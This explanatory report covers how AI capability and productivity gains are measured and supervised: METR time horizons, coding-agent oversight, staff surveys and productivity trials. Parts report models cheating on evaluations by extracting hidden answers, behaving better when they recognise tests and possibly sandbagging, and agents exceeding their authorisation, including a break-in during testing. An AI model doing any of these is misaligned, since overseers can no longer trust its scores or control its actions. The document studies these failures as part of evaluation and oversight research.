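Researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first model and 5,000 for its replacement. The replacements performed better overall, but their compatibility scores with the original models ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new model got 60% of the cases wrong that the old model had got right.

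Scores that low require a weak old model. If the replacement is at least as accurate overall, the score can be as low as 0.40 only if the old model was right in at most 62.5% of cases. In the hospital example, the score can't fall below 0.98, because only 2 of the 95 patients that the old model got right can become errors, yet those two errors cause all the harm. A high score shows that an update brings few new errors, but the operator also needs to know whether they occur in cases she has stopped checking.

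Developers can train a new model to be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty to the usual training objective for errors on cases the old model got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility further reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) connects this work with a design guideline for AI products, "Update and adapt cautiously". The experiments used simple classifiers, so they don't show how often updates to today's language models cause errors on cases the previous version got right.

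### Do experienced users of coding agents stop supervising?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses field data to examine how supervision of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

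Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", as the increase is only 4 turns in 100. Many interruptions are also not error corrections. When Anthropic classified the reasons, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

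More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. A user who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing permission, but one who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent worked well for, so the comparison may partly reflect who kept using it.

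People can also intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To tell whether staff were supervising well or had become complacent, we would need to know how many of the agent's errors they missed, which the study doesn't report.

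A later experiment did count missed errors, though only for people who approved each step. Anthropic reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announces that an automated check will replace most permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

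Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting her own files. But the decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were low from the start. A check that catches 5% of errors instead of 17% catches about 70% fewer, even though the operator still clicks the same button.

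The same article reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests. An attentive user would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were acceptable, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they still use judgement when a decision seems worth their time.

Together, the two sets of data suggest that complacency is more likely when users approve each step than when they stop doing so. An experienced user who stops approving every command may lose little protection if she had been approving them without reading. Whether she supervises better afterwards depends on how closely she watches and whether she can see errors in time to stop them. Programmers can run tests and undo many changes, but Anthropic acknowledges that the move away from step-by-step approval may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking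 a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

Users also seem to have gradually given the agent more freedom. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sudden jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. If trust did contribute, some users may have carried it over from one model to the next.

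*Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people check an assistant less when it has always been right, and so may learn less about judging for themselves. It cites earlier research in which people who had seen an automated aid fail checked its advice more. This could become a problem as agents improve. If the paper is right, operators check least, and are least practised at checking, after a long run without errors. An update may then move the errors to places they no longer look.

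## How are gains in capability measured?

An operator who counts a model's successes and failures learns about a new version only after starting to use it. Evaluators try to find out sooner by running each model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most benchmarks produce a percentage of tasks solved, which is hard to relate to anyone's job. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, instead converts its results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

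### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Converting a data file by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

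METR hires professionals with about five years' experience and times them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the time. A model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

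Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve that METR (2026) gives is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the task length and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length $h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

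$$t_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. If a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, then $\beta$ is $0.6/\ln 2$, or about 0.87, and a 50% horizon of 320 minutes corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes.

| Task length (human time) | Predicted success |
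| --- | --- |
| 640 minutes | 35% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 65 minutes | 80% |
| 20 minutes | 92% |

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model takes to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Which figure an operator needs

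An operator needs the 80% horizon to decide what to hand over. Suppose her checks catch four failures in five. On tasks at the 50% horizon, half of the attempts fail and one attempt in ten is a failure she misses, so about 17% of the work she accepts is wrong. At the 80% horizon, the share is about 5%. The 50% horizon is a good enough guide only if failures are obvious and easy to recover from, as when a program doesn't run and she can try again.

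Even an 80% success rate is too low for some work. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, points out that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot. On the example curve, a model reaches 98% only on tasks shorter than four minutes.

That last figure is less certain than the others because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so that its success rate decays like a radioactive material. With a half-life of 320 minutes, the 80% point would be at 103 minutes instead of 65, and the 98% point at about nine. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

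### From METR's tasks to an operator's own

A system with a 50% success rate can perform very unevenly across tasks. METR found that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who gives a system the same kind of task every day could therefore see it succeed nearly always or almost never, and retrying a failed task may not help.

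An operator also has to convert METR's task times to her own. METR's times come from professionals who don't know the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held elsewhere, an 80% horizon of 65 minutes would cover jobs that take an experienced operator about 4 to 13 minutes. The comparison used only a small set of tasks, but an operator who judges a task's length by how long it takes her will probably hand over too much.

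Horizons also differ between fields. METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model with a 320-minute horizon on software could have a horizon of three to eight minutes on visual computer use.

Automatic scoring can also overstate capability, since code can pass its tests and still be badly written or unsuitable for the project. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems.

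Naam makes a broader version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. Data from real work are closer to what an operator wants to know. But staff tend to give better models harder or vaguer tasks, even among tasks of the same length, which could hide part of the improvement.

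### The latest values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. In March METR had corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the value for Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly lower than January's 320 minutes. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
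| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. An operator who saw only the 50% figure might start giving the model jobs twice as long without good evidence that it could do them reliably. However, the confidence intervals are so wide that the true 80% horizon could have risen a lot or fallen.

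In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when Astra came out, so the two claims are roughly consistent.

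The update also includes tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on code and mathematics by having a program check its answers and rewarding the correct ones, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Operators whose work can't be checked automatically should expect less from a new version than the headline time horizon suggests.

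The estimate of a model's horizon can also change because the test changes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the new value is within the old one's margin of error.

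Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are larger gains in capability than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also suggests that an operator would gain little reliability by giving a system 5-minute tasks instead of 20-minute ones.

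### Why the best models are the hardest to measure

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve almost everything in it. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The results showed that the model's time horizon was at least several hours but set hardly any upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

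When there are few hard tasks, small changes in the analysis can have large effects. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. The small gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 80% may therefore be partly due to a few failures on very short tasks.

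A few tasks can affect long time horizons just as much. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, nearly all because of five machine-learning tasks. Training on these tasks would have given the model an unfair advantage, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done so, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that type of task. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' horizons were the previous year.

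METR is also unsure how long its longest tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that it rated at eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions. Its estimates for the rest are often wrong by a factor of two or more. The tasks with the longest estimates probably include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to fall in that group. METR thinks correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizon by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

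These problems matter less for the long-run trend, because a task that is unusually easy for one model is often easy for the others too. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident about the rate of growth than about any single model. The trend is less useful to an operator choosing between two recent models, and METR advises against caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

### Cheating and test harnesses

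In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured capability depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
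| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for an operator, who can't use a program that only appears to work. An overseer who wants to know the most a model could do has reason to look at the higher figures, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR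 says the review did not change its conclusions.

The result can also be affected by the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new testing software, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 moved from 289 to 270 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from 122 to 164. Both shifts are well within the margin of error. But two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored higher on the old software by more than chance would explain, and METR thinks the old software's harness brought out slightly better performance from them. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR added that the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats.

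An operator should ask how closely the testers' harness, the software around the model, resembles her own. If her company has built its own harness, a published score may not apply to its system, and changing the harness can make the system more or less reliable even when the supplier has updated nothing.

### Composite indices and costs

One way around saturation is to combine many benchmarks into a single index, so that harder ones take over as models outgrow the easier ones. The usual method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. Each model has an unknown ability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores with the formula

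$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

This is the same kind of curve as METR's, but it bases difficulty on how models perform rather than on how long people take. If two benchmarks have equally steep curves, a rise from 10% to 30% on the harder one counts as much as a rise from 50% to 79% on the easier one. A rise from 98% to 99% counts about half as much, but chance or faulty questions could easily produce it.

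The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR used it in a November report on Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the choice of models affects this result. Among public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding models that Anthropic has built but not released.

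An index helps an overseer track how fast the field is moving, but it is much less useful to an operator. A point on the index doesn't correspond to anything in her work, and a model can rise on the index while getting worse at one of her tasks. Any cheating or harness effects in the component scores also carry over to the index.

METR has also proposed a measure in dollars, called the "expenditure horizon." The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried the idea on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

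Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure does not saturate, because further speedups are always possible. But METR tested it on only one project, which people had already made more than 20 times faster, and METR is very uncertain about how much the human work cost.

### When a model recognises the test

All these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. The problem is most serious for alignment evaluations, which test a model's tendencies, such as whether it stays within its instructions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested, and that they behave better then. It adds that capable models may also hold back on tests of ability, in which case their scores would understate what they can do.

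Evaluators look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in several ways. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* describes a measurement of how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. This shows whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute), using four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI company.

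Another method is to read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. The count is probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Researchers can also find a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with recognising tests, weaken that pattern and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test.

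The published rates vary widely. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports a rate of about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's tests, counting only awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic weakened the relevant pattern, that rate fell to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. For OpenAI's o3, the wiki reports 2.3% before a type of safety training and 4.5% after it. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that one model is more aware than the other.

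Comparing the size of an improvement with the rise in awareness of being tested can help show whether awareness explains the improvement. In o3, the same training cut covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%, a fall of 12.6 percentage points, while awareness rose by only 2.2 points. If both figures come from comparable runs, the extra awareness can explain only a small part of the fall, unless the model recognised many more tests than it mentioned.

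Models' awareness of evaluations appears to be increasing. In a note from November 2026, METR describes how Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a model can tell that a test is about its behaviour, testers can't assume it will behave as well in ordinary work.

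Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases in deployment but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5% and may report that the rate has halved, although it is still 5% in deployment. Testers could count only the runs in which the model showed no awareness of being tested, which would give the correct 5% if they could identify every such run. But the tests a model fails to recognise may differ from the rest, as the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol did not cheat differed from those on which it did.

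Weakening the internal pattern avoids this selection problem but might disturb the model in other ways, so Anthropic has compared it with random changes. According to a system card (the document a company publishes about a model's testing) quoted on Ivanov's forum page, weakening one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects. Recognising the test therefore seems to have reduced the model's misaligned behaviour. With the pattern weakened, the model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but this comparison is unfair to the newly tested model because Anthropic had not weakened the pattern in the other two.

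Evaluators are also trying to make tests more realistic, though METR is unsure whether it can make them realistic enough. It is exploring tools that detect when a model is reasoning about a test, and it may study how companies could track and investigate incidents in real use. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI found far less awareness of being tested when it based its tests on production use than in its usual pre-release tests.

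A very good result can be difficult to interpret for the same reason. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may behave much better, or it may be better at recognising the exercise, and OpenAI's percentages don't show which. METR had warned in June that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

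An operator's own audit is less exposed to this problem than a laboratory test. She can choose which outputs to examine after the system produces them, so the task contains no sign that anyone will check it. The audit covers only her own kind of work and may require hundreds of outputs to find a rare failure, but those outputs were produced under the conditions she wants to know about.

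## How well do people judge the gains they feel?

Benchmark scores measure how a model performs alone on tasks that testers chose. To find out how much the model helps with their own work, people usually rely on experience, and AI companies survey their staff. Both methods produce estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or organisation's work. An operator may use her estimate to decide what to hand over to the AI. Companies have also used staff opinions as evidence that a model can't yet take over AI research. These judgments can be wrong, as in a 2025 experiment where programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

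### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 programmers recruited by METR worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects. On average, a task took two hours and the programmer had five years' experience with the project. Before each task, the programmer predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

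The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The programmers misjudged the difference AI made, but they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their predictions correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59).

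That difference is hard to notice. Each programmer did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so the variation in length could easily obscure a 20% change. Nobody did the same task both ways, and a programmer who uses AI for a task never learns how long it would have taken by hand.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had high standards and averaged over a million lines of code. A newcomer or someone starting a small project might have gained time even with the models used in the trial, which are now long out of date. The trial still shows how far people can misjudge the effect of a tool they have just spent weeks using.

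### A second trial with newer tools

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were switching to coding agents. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The other 47 took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

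The main reason is that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

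Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. The 67% figure applies only if she would have done the two long tasks by hand without AI.

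Other problems made the results harder to interpret. One programmer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done manually. Others let an agent run while they worked on something else and found it hard to say how long either job had taken. METR still concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, but the trial is only weak evidence of how much.

### Why a slower task can feel faster

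People may mistake saved effort for saved time, which could explain the 2025 result. Reading a draft is less tiring than writing one, even if fixing it takes longer. Some of the programmers found that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone was trading speed for ease, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

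People may also fail to count the time they spend waiting for the AI and dealing with its output. For 74 of the tasks, METR used screen recordings to label what the programmers were doing, to within about ten seconds. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9%, or about 5 and 11 minutes of a 119-minute task. Forgetting all 16 minutes would account for less than half of the 39-minute underestimate, so waiting is at most a small part of the explanation.

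Outside an experiment, people also choose to give AI the tasks that suit it. This affects almost any estimate based on everyday use, though it could not have caused the error in the 2025 trial, because programmers had defined the tasks before the coin toss. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. By that estimate, staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI.

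METR treats these figures as rough upper limits, partly because they leave out everything people did without the agent. In METR's example, someone spends four hours coding at four times her normal speed and four hours in meetings. Her day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so she seems to have worked 2.5 times as fast. But if she spent half of her eight-hour day coding before she had AI, doing that same day's work with AI would have taken five hours, which is only 1.6 times as fast. Getting the higher figure requires assuming that she would otherwise have written all the extra code by hand.

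People often use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which such work made up 27% of what staff did with Claude. In a small sample from one METR staff member, it made up about 47% of the estimated manual time.

### How a tenfold speed-up can add little

Suppose an analyst writes reports for eight hours a day, and each hour's work is worth $100. A coding agent lets her build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. She gives up an hour of reports to build one, and the dashboard is worth $120. The value of her daily output rises from $800 to $820, or 2.5%.

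She is right that the agent makes her ten times as fast at building dashboards. Her whole day's work would have taken 17 hours by hand, so she worked 2.1 times as fast over the day, but neither figure measures how much more she produced.

She never built a dashboard by hand, so it was probably worth less to her than the $1,000 of reports she would have given up. She builds one now, so it is presumably worth at least $100. The gain could therefore be from nothing to $900 a day, and the nine hours she saved determine only the upper limit.

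METR (2026) calls work a "Cadillac task" when people do it only because AI has made it quick. In *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), one of the two researchers gives himself as an example. He began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Months of work had shrunk to minutes, but he had hardly built any apps before, which suggests he didn't value them much.

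METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much AI raises the value of what they produce, and it normally lies between the other two. In METR's example, a programmer splits her day between documents and code changes, and AI speeds up only the code changes. The value of her output is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so she needs both.

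| Speed-up on code changes | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.50× |
| 5× | 1.67× | 2.24× | 3.00× |

If someone asks her how long her current work would have taken without AI, she will give the figure in the last column. That figure is close to the uplift in value when the speed-up is small, but much too high when the speed-up is large, even if she estimates every task perfectly. This kind of overstatement is therefore likely to grow as agents improve.

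The order in the table depends on people dividing their time sensibly. If the programmer wrongly believes AI speeds up a task, she may spend more time on it and produce less of value than before.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. For the two whose published work it could see, METR was confident that they had overstated the gain.

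The sample is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although its own staff and their contacts responded much more often. METR staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected, or overcorrected, their estimates for it.

### Staff surveys as evidence of risk

Anthropic's staff have reported large gains too. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a productivity gain of 50% in late 2025. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes a survey of fewer than 20 people, and METR considers its own respondents' median of 2× consistent with that survey. In March, the median answer in another Anthropic survey was 4×. The surveys covered different people and may have asked different questions, so they don't show that uplift rose from 1.5×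 to 4× in a few months.

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also asked 16 employees what Claude Opus 4.6 could do without them. The company had to judge whether the model might automate research and development, which could lead to a catastrophe if AI progress became too fast to control. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on the survey to conclude that the risk was very low.

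METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence in that part of the report did not adequately support the conclusion. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, even though the difference matters a great deal for a risk this serious.

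The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a higher risk level in the company's safety policy. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

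Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but following up only the worrying answers can correct only those that overrated the model. Any of the other 11 could also have misread the threshold. METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

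One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". Anthropic replied in correspondence that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the count in its public report, so it wrote a second version of its review that dropped this objection but kept its criticisms of the sample size, the answer options and the framing.

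METR also cited its 2025 trial as a reason to doubt that staff could answer such questions accurately. The programmers in the trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake about Claude's abilities, the model would be further from replacing a researcher than they thought. But judging time saved is different from predicting what a fairly new model could do with better tools, so the trial gives a reason to trust the survey less without showing whether staff overestimated or underestimated Claude.

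Even a perfect survey would have left part of the risk unexamined. METR argues that progress could speed up dramatically without AI fully replacing people, if AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence came only after the model's release, so a company can't use the same kind of evidence to decide whether to release its next model.

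METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted indicators that would show acceleration earlier, such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms over time. The review was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company made no redactions, and METR wants to end the general veto in future reviews. Anthropic published another risk report in August. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of it but had not.

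### Has the error shrunk with newer models?

Programmers who say that AI speeds them up are more likely to be right now than in early 2025, but it is unclear whether they have become better at judging by how much. In its survey report, METR says the 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that compared felt and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The second trial is a poor benchmark for self-reports because it probably understates the true gain. Its 18% saving in working time means working about 1.2 times as fast, far below the survey's median of 3×, but some of that gap comes from the tasks and people missing from the trial.

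Other evidence still suggests that people overstate their gains. Looking back to March 2025, METR's respondents gave a median estimate that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. At about that time, AI was slowing down the programmers in the first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

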